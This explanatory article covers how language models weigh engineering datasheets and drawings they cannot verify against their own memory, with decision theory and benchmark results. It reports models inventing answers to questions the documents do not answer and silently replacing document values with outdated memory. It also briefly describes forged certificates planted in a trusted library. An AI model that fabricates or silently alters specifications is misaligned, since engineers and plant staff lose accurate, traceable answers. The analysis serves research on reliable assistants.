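# How AI systems handle technical specifications and diagrams they cannot verify

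## What it means to rely on a specification the model cannot check

A specification is a document or drawing that describes how something is built, how it behaves or how it should be used. Examples include datasheets, manuals, wiring schematics and descriptions of software interfaces. Engineers and programmers now routinely give specifications to language models, which often cannot test them against the things they describe.

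Suppose a technician asks an assistant for the safe operating pressure of a steel vessel. The assistant has only a scanned datasheet that reads "maximum working pressure 16 bar". It cannot look at the nameplate, measure the wall or pressure-test the vessel. It answers 16 bar, but from the page alone it can confirm almost none of the conditions that would make this answer correct: that the manufacturer got the number right, that the sheet belongs to this vessel, that nobody has altered the vessel since, and that the scanner and the model both captured the digits correctly.

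Something similar has happened without AI. In September 2010, a natural gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 37 homes (Los Angeles Times, 2011). According to a January 2011 letter from the US accident investigator, the NTSB (2011), drawings held by the operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, showed seamless grade X42 steel pipe, 30 inches across, with a 0.375-inch wall. The company put the maximum allowable pressure at 400 pounds per square inch. But the pipe in the ground had a welded seam along its length. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, the federal pipeline regulator notes that some of the seams were welded only on the outside, and that the pressure at the rupture site had stayed below the documented limit.

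An assistant given only those drawings would have found little to object to. Barlow's formula, the usual estimate of the pressure at which a pipe wall begins to yield, is twice the yield strength times the wall thickness, divided by the diameter. X42 steel has a minimum yield strength of 42,000 psi, so the recorded values give 2 × 42,000 × 0.375 / 30 = 1,050 psi, more than two and a half times the stated limit. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the seam is as strong as the rest of the wall, and the drawings were wrong about the seam. The CPUC, California's utilities regulator, quotes the NTSB's chair as saying that even a layperson could see the patchwork of welds, but the layperson would have had to be looking at the wreckage rather than the drawings.

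### Where the model's answer comes from

A model's context is everything it is given for a task, including the question, the instructions, and the scanned datasheet. Its parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without any document. This includes Barlow's formula but almost certainly not the wall thickness of a particular vessel in a particular plant.

The technician in the example attached the datasheet by hand. Often, software instead searches a document store and adds what it finds to the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The risk increases further when the model is an agent, acting through tools over many steps, because it might fetch the datasheet, set the regulator to 16 bar and start the pump before anyone has read the number.

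A knowledge conflict occurs when a document and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. According to *Memory vs. Context* (2026), Longpre and colleagues formalized this in 2021. The term is also used more widely to cover documents that disagree with one another and models whose own answers change with the phrasing of the question. In a famous example from May 2024, a search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the answer was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread that the system had retrieved, and that the model had better information of its own.

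The pressure vessel case is worse in one respect, because the model has no second answer to compare with the 16 bar and so no conflict arises. Using the number only because it appears in the document is deference, and the quality of the result then depends on the quality of the source. Pham Van and Tran write π for the probability that an answer given by the context is right in a particular deployment. This document reliability is a property of the setting, such as a manufacturer's current library or a folder of old scans, and cannot be determined from a single page.

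### Four ways to check a claim, including none

Claims in a specification differ in what evidence could show them to be wrong. A reader can check some using only the document, such as sums, unit conversions, and whether a table matches the drawing beside it. *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* describes how the German computer scientist David Kriesel copied a construction plan and found one room labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it labelled with a smaller figure. The machine had changed both 21.11 and 17.42 to 14.13. Kriesel could tell from the copy alone that something was wrong, without knowing anything else about the building.

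Comparing a specification's text with its diagrams can reveal that they disagree, but often doesn't show which is correct. Polek (2008), in *Mx manual scrutinized in Colgan 1900D crash*, describes the maintenance manual of the Beech 1900D, a small airliner. The written instructions for the elevator trim drum were correct, but the illustration showed the drum 180 degrees from its proper position. A reader who compares the two can tell that one is wrong, but needs information from outside the manual to find out which.

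A model can use its parametric knowledge to check a claim that touches public science or a public standard. Huang and Liu (2026), in *SpecRead*, altered passages from the documentation of an open-source chip, in one case changing the number of rounds in an encryption unit to 9, 11 and 13. The published AES standard sets 10, 12 and 14, so a model that knows the standard could object even if nothing else in the document contradicted the change. A model can use its knowledge of physics in the same way. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, describe a loaded beam on a bed that can push but not pull. The loads and dimensions determine that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version of the problem a dial gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower, a contradiction that appears only once someone works through the mechanics.

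Other claims can be checked only by testing. An agent can call the software interface it has just read about, or run a simulator on a circuit. After rigging an aircraft's trim system, a mechanic can move the control and watch which way the tab goes. In August 2003, a Beech 1900D crashed off Massachusetts the day after maintenance staff replaced its forward trim cable, and both pilots died. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Beechcraft 1900D N240CJ, Tuesday 26 August 2003* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was improper replacement of the cable and an inadequate functional check, which left the trim working in reverse. The NTSB listed the manual's erroneous drawing and the crew's failure to follow the checklist as contributing factors. A better functional check could therefore have caught the fault even though the drawing was wrong.

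The assistant cannot check some claims at all. A single datasheet usually contains claims of all these kinds, as an invented but ordinary one for the steel vessel shows.

| Line on the datasheet | What can test it |
|---|---|
| Maximum working pressure 16 bar (232 psi) | The page itself: 16 bar is 232 psi, so the two figures agree |
| Shell of P265GH steel, yield strength 265 MPa | Parametric knowledge: the public standard for this steel has the same minimum for thin plate |
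| Pressure transmitter on controller channel 3, values in kPa | The world: an agent with read access can see whether the channel gives plausible values in kPa |
| Serial number 4471, shell wall 8 mm | Nothing within reach: someone has to visit the vessel with an ultrasonic gauge |

The conversion, the steel grade and the channel can all pass their checks even if the sheet describes a neighboring vessel. Passing is some evidence that the manufacturer was careful, but very little evidence about the wall, on which the safe pressure depends. Which claims the assistant can check also depends on what it has to check them against. With a recent inspection record, for example, it could compare the 8 mm figure.

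### How a specification misleads

A source error is an error in the document itself. Some documents, like the Beech illustration, are wrong when issued, while others become outdated. *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) describes an assistant for two particle accelerator facilities. Its initial files came mostly from one physicist over 30 years, and the team had to check whether they were still current before using them.

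A specification can also be accurate, but for a different version or unit. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a gas turbine controller in which a logic block named RUNG_1 occurs in more than 150 separate places. A correct diagram of one RUNG_1 is wrong for most of the others, so the system lists the candidates and asks the user which one they mean.

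Other documents are incomplete. The accelerator team found during testing that its files lacked the naming schemes and the locations of electronics racks. Much of this information was in spreadsheets, schematics and databases that the system could not process. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed details such as overflow handling or reset behaviour from specifications for digital circuits. They also added contradictions, such as a reset that is synchronous in one section and asynchronous in another, and vague wording that permits several designs. Finally, a document may be forged, such as a pressure certificate for a vessel that nobody tested.

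Contradictions are the easiest faults in a specification for a careful reader to find, since the conflicting details are both in the document. A reader who knows what should be there can also notice a gap. But a coherent specification that is outdated, meant for the neighbouring unit, or skilfully forged may look exactly like a good one.

A reading error, by contrast, occurs when the document is correct but the model extracts the wrong thing from it. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) explains that a single table entry in a hardware datasheet can be a critical constraint, and that its meaning often depends on headers, units and condition fields it shares with other entries. The 16 bar figure, for example, might hold only up to 120 °C, with the temperature given in a column heading. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues,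 2026), a benchmark of professional documents, describes models that found the right plot in an engineering datasheet but returned values well outside the range of its curves. Other models quoted sections of a deed that an amendment in the same file had already replaced. This counts as a reading error rather than an outdated source because the file contained the amendment. The best model passed under a third of the benchmark's deliberately hard items. Garre and colleagues stress that such failures are hard to see from outside, since the clause exists and the number is on the page.

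The two kinds of error need different remedies. Another model or a person can catch a reading error by rereading the page. Rereading would not have revealed the error in the San Bruno drawings, because the drawings themselves were wrong.

Errors introduced by copying fall between source errors and reading errors. Kriesel had deliberately switched off text recognition, but the scanner replaced patches of the image itself. The original plan was right and the scan was wrong, so a model that reads the scan perfectly still gets the room wrong. For the model this is a source error, because the document it received is wrong. But the remedy is to go back to the original, which requires a record of where the document came from, who issued it and which revision it is (its provenance). Fu and Gabriel ran into both kinds of error at once. They first had a vision-language model, which takes images as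 well as text, reconstruct a controller's logic from a 6,979-page printout. The printout's labels did not consistently match the identifiers inside the controller, which careful reading could not fix. The model also lost connections that crossed page boundaries and reported components on pages with no diagram. When they consulted the controls engineers, they learned that the design software could export the whole structure directly.

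### Why refusing is no solution

A model that declined to answer from any document it could not verify would be nearly useless as an assistant, even though declining sounds prudent in the case of the vessel. The facts people need from specifications mostly exist nowhere else.

Part of the problem is the model's limited capacity. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that facts without any pattern, such as numerical constants or the attributes of rare things, are hard to compress, so a model of finite size must get some of them wrong. In their idealised setting, learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error of at most ε and confidence 1 − δ takes at least on the order of (m/ε²) · log(m/δ) training examples, so halving the tolerated error quadruples the requirement. For private facts, there are normally no training examples at all. Fu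 and Gabriel note that no two power plants have identical configurations, and the one turbine controller they examined most closely has 28,189 logic blocks and 29,721 signals. Site rules commonly keep such data inside the plant. The model also has no training data on components released after it was trained.

The other reason is that most specifications are right. The evidence for this is everyday practice more than any count. People order parts, wire cabinets and fly aircraft from such documents, and mostly it works. Pham Van and Tran score a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. A model that always declines therefore scores zero, while one that always follows the document scores above zero on average whenever π is above one half. But a burst vessel does more harm than a one-point penalty reflects, so the threshold for acting has to depend on what a mistake would do. Fu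 and Gabriel's system refuses selectively, declining requests it does not support and stopping when it cannot find a named component. *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark on engineering diagrams, warns that wrong part numbers or quantities could lead to mis-installation or safety incidents, and advises against deployment without human oversight.

### How little direct evidence there is

Few experiments have tested how language models handle bad engineering specifications, and those are very recent. In September 2026, Huang and Liu knew of no earlier benchmark that directly scored comprehension of hardware specifications. Theirs has 383 questions, all from one chip project, and full results for only one small model. Zhao and colleagues call their July 2026 work, which covers two models, the first systematic study of defective specifications in generating Verilog, a language for describing circuits.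 Yang and Wang tested 14 models, but on textbook-style mechanics problems rather than datasheets. *GDP.pdf* has 100 items spread evenly over ten fields, so only about ten come from engineering, and those mainly test reading.

Much of the remaining evidence on deference comes from general question answering, medicine and software. It applies best where a model has parametric knowledge relevant to the claim, as with a steel grade or a well-known protocol, and poorly to details like the wall thickness of vessel 4471, for which the model has no prior answer to keep or change. The accidents show that official documents can be wrong in ways that matter, but they do not show how often, and they involved human readers rather than models.

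Experiments of this design can also only test for flaws that are detectable from the model's input, and running more of them will not remove that limit. Yang and Wang's flaws are provable from the problem text, and Huang and Liu's contradictions are inside the excerpt, because otherwise nobody could mark a model down for missing them. If two pipelines have identical drawings, but one is seamless as drawn and the other has a bad weld, the model receives the same input for both, so no test could fairly ask it to tell them apart. A test could instead score whether the model presents 400 psi as a fact about the pipe or as a figure that holds only if the pipe matches the drawing.

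## When following the document is the right decision

Whether an assistant should act on a datasheet it cannot test depends on how often such datasheets are right and how serious a mistake would be. It also depends on any relevant knowledge the assistant already has, which may conflict with the datasheet. In October 2026, Pham Van and Tran modeled this as a decision problem using statistical tools, some of them more than fifty years old. In their model, the answer is easy for the steel vessel and less obvious for knowledge conflicts.

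### Two sources, one answer

In the model, a question has one true answer. The document gives one candidate answer, and the language model's parametric knowledge (its memory) may give another. The system either answers or abstains.

Pham Van and Tran score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Committing to an answer that has probability q of being right therefore earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is above zero only when q is above 1/2. The best policy is to commit to the most probable candidate if its probability exceeds 1/2, and otherwise abstain. C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970.

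The model has no memory to consult about the steel vessel, so q equals π, and following the datasheet is the better choice whenever π is above one half.

Conflicts take more work. When the two candidates differ, at most one is right. Pham Van and Tran use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to get the odds that the document and not the memory is right:

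odds after the evidence = (ρc / ρm) × P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | memory right)

ρc is the share of conflicts in which the document is right, and ρm is the share in which the memory is right. Their ratio is the prior, which, like π, depends on the deployment. The second fraction represents the evidence, which changes the odds only if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

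### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the documents in a plant's library are right 95% of the time and the model's memory is right 60% of the time on the same questions. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match. Now suppose the two disagree on a question.

The document and the model's memory can disagree in three ways. The document is right and the memory wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, the memory is right and the document wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and both are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Disagreements therefore have a total probability of 0.43, and the document is right in 0.38/0.43 = 88% of them. This is seven points lower than the document's overall 95%, but the model should still follow the document.

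With a worse library, in which 70% of the documents are right, the three probabilities become 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. The document is now right in 0.28/0.58 = 48% of disagreements and the memory in 31%. Both are below one half, so the model should abstain, although following the document would lose only about 0.03 points per conflict.

Evidence can change these figures. In the 95% library, for example, the sheet's revision date might be earlier than the equipment's last rebuild, a sign that is four times as common on wrong sheets as on right ones. The odds of document against memory then fall from about 13 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The probability that the document is right falls from 88% to 0.38/(0.38 + 4 × 0.05) = 66%, because it is also more likely that both are wrong.

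### What a mistake costs and what a check is worth

Scoring a wrong answer at −1 suits a quiz. If a mistake costs L times what a right action gains, acting pays on average only when q is above L/(1 + L). With L = 19 the threshold is 95%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the same trade-off into test instructions: answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

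If a mistake loses 19 times what a right action gains, following a document that has an 88% chance of being right produces an average net loss of 1.4 times that gain (0.88 − 19 × 0.12). Abstaining scores zero. A check that always revealed whether the document was right would let the model act only in the 88% of cases where it is, so the check is worth up to 0.88 of the gain. If a mistake loses only as much as a right action gains, the same check is worth 0.12, because the model would have followed the document anyway and usually been right.

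Real checks miss some errors. Suppose a check never rejects a right document and catches 90% of wrong ones. A document that passes is then right with probability 98.7%, which is enough to act on, and the check is worth about 0.66. If the check catches only half of the wrong documents, a pass raises the probability to 94%, which is still below the threshold. The model would abstain whatever the result, so the check is worth nothing. In this example, a check has to catch more than 60% of wrong documents to be worth anything. This is a reason against using easy checks, such as confirming that 16 bar equals 232 psi, when they would seldom catch the kind of error that is feared.

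Abstaining may also cause harm, because a stopped pump can do damage. If the harm from doing nothing is twice the benefit of a right action, the threshold for acting drops from 95% to 85%. Following the document is then again the right decision in the 88% case when no check is available.

A user could state the confidence threshold in the prompt, but models do not reliably keep to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train a model to do so left its behaviour almost the same at every threshold. The training algorithm compared several answers to the same question and divided their rewards by the spread of rewards within the group. When a group contained only right and wrong answers, this division cancelled the effect of the penalty's size. A mistake at a 90% threshold, with a penalty of 9, then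 had no more effect on training than a mistake at a 50% threshold, with a penalty of 1.

After He and colleagues removed the division and rescaled the rewards, a small model did respond to the stated accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The questions came from mathematics, science and general knowledge, so it is unclear how well the training carries over to engineering documents.

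### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

Many systems settle conflicts with a rule that their designers choose in advance. Pham Van and Tran show that the average score of any such rule is a straight line in π. If a rule scores S(1) when the document is right and S(0) when it is wrong, its average is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

The invented example, with memory right 60% of the time and a mistake again costing 1, gives three such lines.

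| Fixed rule | π = 0.20 | π = 0.50 | π = 0.70 | π = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Answer only if document and memory agree | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Always follow the document | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Someone who knew π could pick the best entry in each column. In this example, they would answer from memory when π is below 1/3, answer only on agreement from there up to about 71%, and follow the document above that. Their scores form a convex curve along the upper edge of the three lines, flat at first and steeper after each switch. No single line matches that curve along its whole length, so every fixed rule scores lower than this person for some values of π.

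The proof assumes that deployments differ only in π, so wrong documents must have the same kinds of errors everywhere and the model's memory must be equally good. It also compares deployments. A plant whose library is always 95% right loses nothing in this example by always following it. The result matters more for someone who sells one assistant to many plants, or whose assistant reads both a controlled library and a folder of old scans.

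### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

Because π is hard to obtain, some designers have looked for a signal inside the language model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Contrastive decoding computes these probabilities with and without the document in the context, and uses the difference.

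Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, or CAD, because models often paid too little attention to their context. For each possible token, CAD computes

score = p(with document) × [p(with document) / p(without document)]^α

and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. A token that the document made likelier gets a boost, and α sets the strength of the boost.

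Suppose the chip documentation that Huang and Liu altered gives 11 rounds for an encryption unit that should have 12. Again with invented numbers, the model assigns 11 a probability of 60% with the documentation and 10% without it. It assigns 12 a probability of 30% with the documentation and 80% without it, and one other token has 10% in both cases. With α = 1, CAD raises the probability of the wrong number from 60% to 94%.

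A fixed α also distorts answers when the document and the memory already agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) therefore recalculates α for every token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists of probabilities. This measure is zero when the lists are identical and largest when they have no token in common. In the example, the divergence is 0.16 and the probability of 11 rises to only 69%, which is a smaller change than with a fixed α but still in the wrong direction.

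If the two lists are exchanged, the documentation favours 12 and the memory favours 11, so the documentation is now right and the memory wrong. The divergence is still 0.16 because it is symmetric, meaning that the order of the lists doesn't affect it. Pham Van and Tran prove that if the size of a disagreement is unrelated to which source is right, no rule that uses the size can beat the best rule that ignores it.

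Symmetry alone does not establish whether the size of the divergence is unrelated to whether the document is right. Wrong documents might tend to be further from the model's expectations than right ones. A large divergence would then be a reason to trust the document less, but AdaCAD gives the document more weight when the divergence is large.

AdaCAD's original tests could hardly expose this, because most of them supplied passages that contained the right answer. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 percentage points over ordinary decoding on question answering. One of their six datasets contained altered passages, but it tests whether a model follows the passage, so repeating the altered answer counts as success. On that dataset, CAD raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 56% to 81%.

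### What happened on GRACE

GRACE, a benchmark by Pham Van and Tran, scores answers against the real world. Its questions are about facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores them as a graph of linked items. Each question comes with four versions of the context. One is correct, one lacks a link needed for the answer, one has a wrong answer in place of the right one, and one contains both answers. The question and the model's unaided knowledge stay the same, so any change in score comes from the context.

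The comparison covers thirteen methods, tested on 675 questions with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B and Llama-3.1-8B, although four of the methods, including CAD and AdaCAD, ran only on Llama. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows some of the methods. The plain reader is an ordinary prompt that lets the model use both the supplied context and its memory, GenRead ignores the context, and Astute RAG combines the context with passages the model writes from memory.

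| Model and method | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain reader | 70.5 | −63.9 |
| Qwen, Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 |
| Qwen, GenRead | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, plain reader | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| Llama, CAD | 60.3 | −45.5 |
| Llama, AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 |

No existing method did well on both correct and wrong contexts. AdaCAD had the highest Llama score on correct contexts and one of the lowest on wrong ones. On 267 questions, Llama could answer correctly on its own but was given a wrong context. The plain reader gave a wrong answer to 20% of these and mostly abstained, while CAD was wrong on 48% and AdaCAD on 70%. Each was right on only 11 to 13%, so amplifying the context's influence mainly turned abstentions into wrong answers.

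Pham Van and Tran also recorded AdaCAD's α at the first token of the answer. For the same question, α was higher with a wrong context than with a correct one in 68% of cases, so a large divergence was only weak evidence that the document was wrong. AdaCAD's score on wrong contexts was lowest where it favored the document most strongly, falling from −38 in the third of cases with the smallest α to −79 in the third with the largest. Among wrong contexts, α was practically the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). This comparison tests only part of their proof's premise, because the document is wrong in both groups.

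*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CAD, AdaCAD and two related methods on other questions and four other models. When the context was wrong but the model could answer correctly without it, every contrastive method gave the right answer less than 3.5% of the time. Ordinary decoding was right only 1 to 5.25% of the time, so contrastive decoding had little accuracy to reduce. Averaged over five benchmarks, AdaCAD also scored below ordinary decoding on three of the four models, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the original tests.

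Jiang and colleagues used the model's confidence, rather than the size of the disagreement, to decide which source to favour. If the model's top token is more probable with the document than without it, their method pushes towards the document, and otherwise it pulls back towards the memory. This raised the share of right answers on those questions to between 16% and 33%. That is a real improvement, but the model still repeats most of the false claims. Confidence is also a doubtful guide for specifications, because a clearly printed wrong number could make a model very confident.

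### Weighing the two sources

Pham Van and Tran's own system tries to provide the separate evidence about the memory and the stated value of π that the theory requires. It first prompts the model six times for short notes, from memory, on the question and the supplied facts. A fact that appears in all six runs counts for more than one that appears once. A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model reads the unedited context together with the notes, now labeled with phrases such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure", and reports separately what the context supports and what its own memory supports.

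A final component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, then adjusts the probabilities of candidates from the context using the user's stated π. The selector learned from data in which one context in four was correct, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user states that half are correct, the odds are 1 to 1, three times as high, so the selector multiplies the odds of each candidate from the context by three. Such a candidate at 40% (odds of 2 to 3) moves to 67% (odds of 2 to 1), and the system commits to it.

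Across all four kinds of context, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best existing method scored 29.4 and 27.5. On wrong contexts, it scored 17.9 with Qwen, compared with −63.9 for the plain reader. Pham Van and Tran also tested mixtures of correct and wrong contexts. With Qwen, the system beat the best rival by 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were correct and by 21 when half were. When 99% were correct, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance, as the theory predicts, because following the document is then already close to the best policy.

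These results overstate the system's ability for two reasons. The experimenters told it the true proportion of correct contexts and had developed it on GRACE, so they themselves call the scores an upper bound. The false facts are also often absurd, which makes them easier to spot than an outdated torque value. One context names Vladimir Lenin as the writer of *The Double Helix*, and George Washington is the false answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts.

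On ClashEval, an outside dataset in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the system only tied with Astute RAG when using Qwen. When using Llama, it lost clearly to GenRead, which ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions. The system's selector gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Pham Van and Tran also measured how many questions the Qwen version could answer with no more than 5% of its answers wrong, the 95% threshold in the high-stakes example. It could answer 93% of the questions when every document was intact, but only 16% when one in ten was altered.

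The most relevant test for specifications is one in which the model knew little. On 1,000 questions about housing law, Qwen's memory was wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader, and raising π to 0.99 brought it up to only 8.8. Pham Van and Tran conclude that there is nothing to merge in such cases, which include private and organisation-specific documents. They advise using a reader that follows the context, or setting π close to 1. Most of what matters on a datasheet for vessel 4471 falls in this category. The decision model still applies, but with no memory to weigh, the decision depends on π, how serious a mistake would be, and how much effort a check would take.

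### The case for always following the document

A plant operator might reasonably tell the assistant to always follow the issued document. None of these experiments measures the value of such a rule to an organisation, so the case for it rests on argument.

One reason to follow the document is that people can audit the result. An inspector who finds a wrong setting can trace it to a page and revision, and somebody can correct that page for everyone. If the assistant had weighed the page against its memory, the inspector would have to reconstruct a judgement based partly on training data nobody at the plant has seen. Responsibility is also clearer. Nobody has approved the assistant's memory, but a manufacturer can be held to the figures it publishes, and an engineer who approves a drawing signs it.

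Silently correcting the document is the bigger danger. Suppose the chip documentation gives 11 rounds, the model remembers 12, and it writes 12 into the driver software without comment. If the designers deliberately built a non-standard unit, the software no longer matches the chip, and the engineer who debugs it has no reason to suspect the round count, because the documentation gives the right one. If the documentation was wrong, the driver works, but the error stays in the documentation for the next reader. GRACE offers some support for this worry. On questions about who owns or leads an organisation, Pham Van and Tran's Qwen system lost 16 points on correct contexts, because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead of a current document.

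Always following the document assumes that the document is probably correct. That assumption is reasonable in a controlled library but not in a folder of old scans. An audit trail helps only after a failure. Investigators traced the incorrect pipe description at San Bruno to the operator's records after the pipeline had exploded.

Following the document is not always right, even when the library is reliable. The invented example assumed that the model's memory is right 60% of the time, but on a famous public standard it may be right 99% of the time. If that memory disagrees with a document from the library whose documents are right 95% of the time, the document is right in only 16% of such conflicts and the memory in 83%. Always following the document would be a mistake there, provided the question is about the standard and not about a chip that departs from it.

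An assistant can distrust a document without overwriting it. In the first example, with memory at 60%, substituting the remembered value was the best choice only when π was below 1/3. When the loss from a mistake is 19 times the gain from being right, even the 83% in favour of the famous standard is too little to act on, and the model should ask. A ban on silent correction therefore sacrifices very little when mistakes are serious. The assistant can attribute the figure to the document, mention any conflict, and use its doubts to decide whether to act, check or stop. That keeps most of the audit trail, and the operator can record the assumed π and the threshold next to the decision.

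Pham Van and Tran measured something close to this, since their system's full answer states both sources. When the context was wrong, the plain Qwen reader gave a wrong answer without warning in 69% of cases, and their system did so in 11%. Their system also raised false alarms on about 13% of correct contexts. They did not test whether people read the warnings or act on them, and staff at a plant where one correct datasheet in eight triggers a warning might soon start ignoring the warnings.

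### Where the numbers come from

Errors in the document and in the model's memory are often related, though the worked example assumed they were independent. A model may have learned a wrong value from an earlier edition of the same manual, or from a forum post that copied it. Such a common-cause error, in which one fault makes several sources or checks fail together, does the most harm when the sources agree. In the example, agreement guaranteed a right answer. But if the memory repeats the same mistake half the time when a document in the 70% library is wrong, the two agree on a right answer in 42% of all cases and on a wrong one in 15%. An answer they agree on is then right only 74% of the time.

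Asking the model repeatedly does not remove the problem. In one of Pham Van and Tran's cases, the model named the same wrong person as the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser in all six runs, and it missed the error when checking its own note. Their prompt for notes also includes the supplied facts, so what the model recalls is not independent of the document. Asking for notes before showing the document would avoid this, but the notes might miss the point in dispute.

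The model also fails against an adversary, because π is an average and an attacker does not pick pages at random. In a library of 1,000 sheets, one forged pressure certificate changes π by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it reduces the probability that the targeted vessel's certificate is right to zero. A forged page does the most damage in the library that the assistant trusts most, so a high π even helps the attacker. Pham Van and Tran state that their system is no defence against a targeted attack, although it can show a conflict if the model happens to have learned the fact in question. Against forgery, the sensible course is to base trust in a page on who could have altered it, not on the library's average error rate, and to look for a check that the attacker does not control.

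Even without an attacker, somebody has to supply π. Pham Van and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and 0.9 or more for curated ones, and they leave estimating it from unlabelled traffic to future work. A rough guess was good enough on GRACE, where the overall score barely changed between settings of 0.1 and 0.5. When mistakes are serious, the estimate has to be more precise. If acting requires 95%, the difference between 93% and 97% determines whether to act, and no one can see that difference by browsing the library. An operator could measure reliability by checking a random sample of sheets against the equipment. Ruling out a reliability below 95% at the usual level of statistical confidence would take 59 sheets in a row without an error. The result would apply only to that library and that kind of claim, since wall thicknesses might be less reliable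 than steel grades.

The sample also has to test the model's answers, because π is the share of answers that are right. This equals the share of documents that are right only if the model reads every sheet correctly. If it misreads one figure in twenty, a library in which 95% of the sheets are right yields right answers only about 90% of the time, which is too low to act on when a mistake does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

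## How accurately models read specifications and diagrams

An operator who knows that 95% of a plant's datasheets are right still has to find out how often the assistant misreads them. The misreading rate depends heavily on the form of the document. The better models reliably find facts in running text, though many also invent facts that aren't in it. On drawings, they identify labelled components well but often get the connections between them wrong.

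### Text, and questions the text does not answer

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) uses a method called RIKER to measure how often models invent answers. RIKER generates documents from a database of made-up facts using fixed templates, whereas tests of document reading usually rely on questions people write about existing documents. Because the facts are made up, no model can have learned them in training, and a program can check every answer against the database.

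Some of the questions are deliberately unanswerable because they ask about something that appears in none of the documents, or about an optional field that a particular document leaves out. The correct response is that the documents do not contain the answer. A technician unknowingly asks the same kind of question when requesting a vessel's test pressure from a datasheet that does not list it.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from late 2025 and earlier, and no closed commercial ones. The table shows how often the tested models invented an answer to a trap question. The 32,000 tokens in its first row are very roughly 24,000 words.

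| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest rate | Median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.2% (GLM 4.5) | 26% |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.2% (GLM 4.5) | 30% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.3% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 41% |

Fewer models could handle the longer documents, so the rows are not directly comparable. For the eleven models that Roig tested at all three lengths, the median rate was 23% at 32,000 tokens and 22% at 128,000, and worsened to 41% at 200,000. The effect of length varied widely between models. GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 14% to 70%, while Qwen3 Next only went from 7% to 10%. All these rates are best cases, because Roig used whichever sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness in word choice) gave each model its lowest rate.

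A model could be good at finding facts and still often invent them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. On the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. An operator who tests an assistant only on figures that are in the datasheets would miss this difference. The exact rates are less certain to hold for real datasheets, since the documents came from templates and Roig notes that the findings all rest on one method.

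### Why a drawing is harder than a photograph

A model can recognise a pump in a photograph from its general shape, even if it misses half the bolts. In a piping drawing, the pump is a small standard symbol, and the important information is which pipes end at it. In many wiring schematics, two crossing lines connect only if there is a dot at the crossing, which may be just a few pixels wide. Two valves can be side by side on the page but belong to different pipes, so nearness is an unreliable sign of connection.

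Drawings and tables also depend on each other. *Enginuity* explains that a service manual typically marks each part in a drawing with a small number and a thin leader line, and the number refers to a row in a parts table. The tables are full of stock codes and part numbers that are rare in ordinary web text, so a model's training offers little help with them. *Enginuity* also cites earlier research in which leading models scored below 60% on scientific diagrams because they relied more on text labels than on visual structure.

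### Finding parts and describing them

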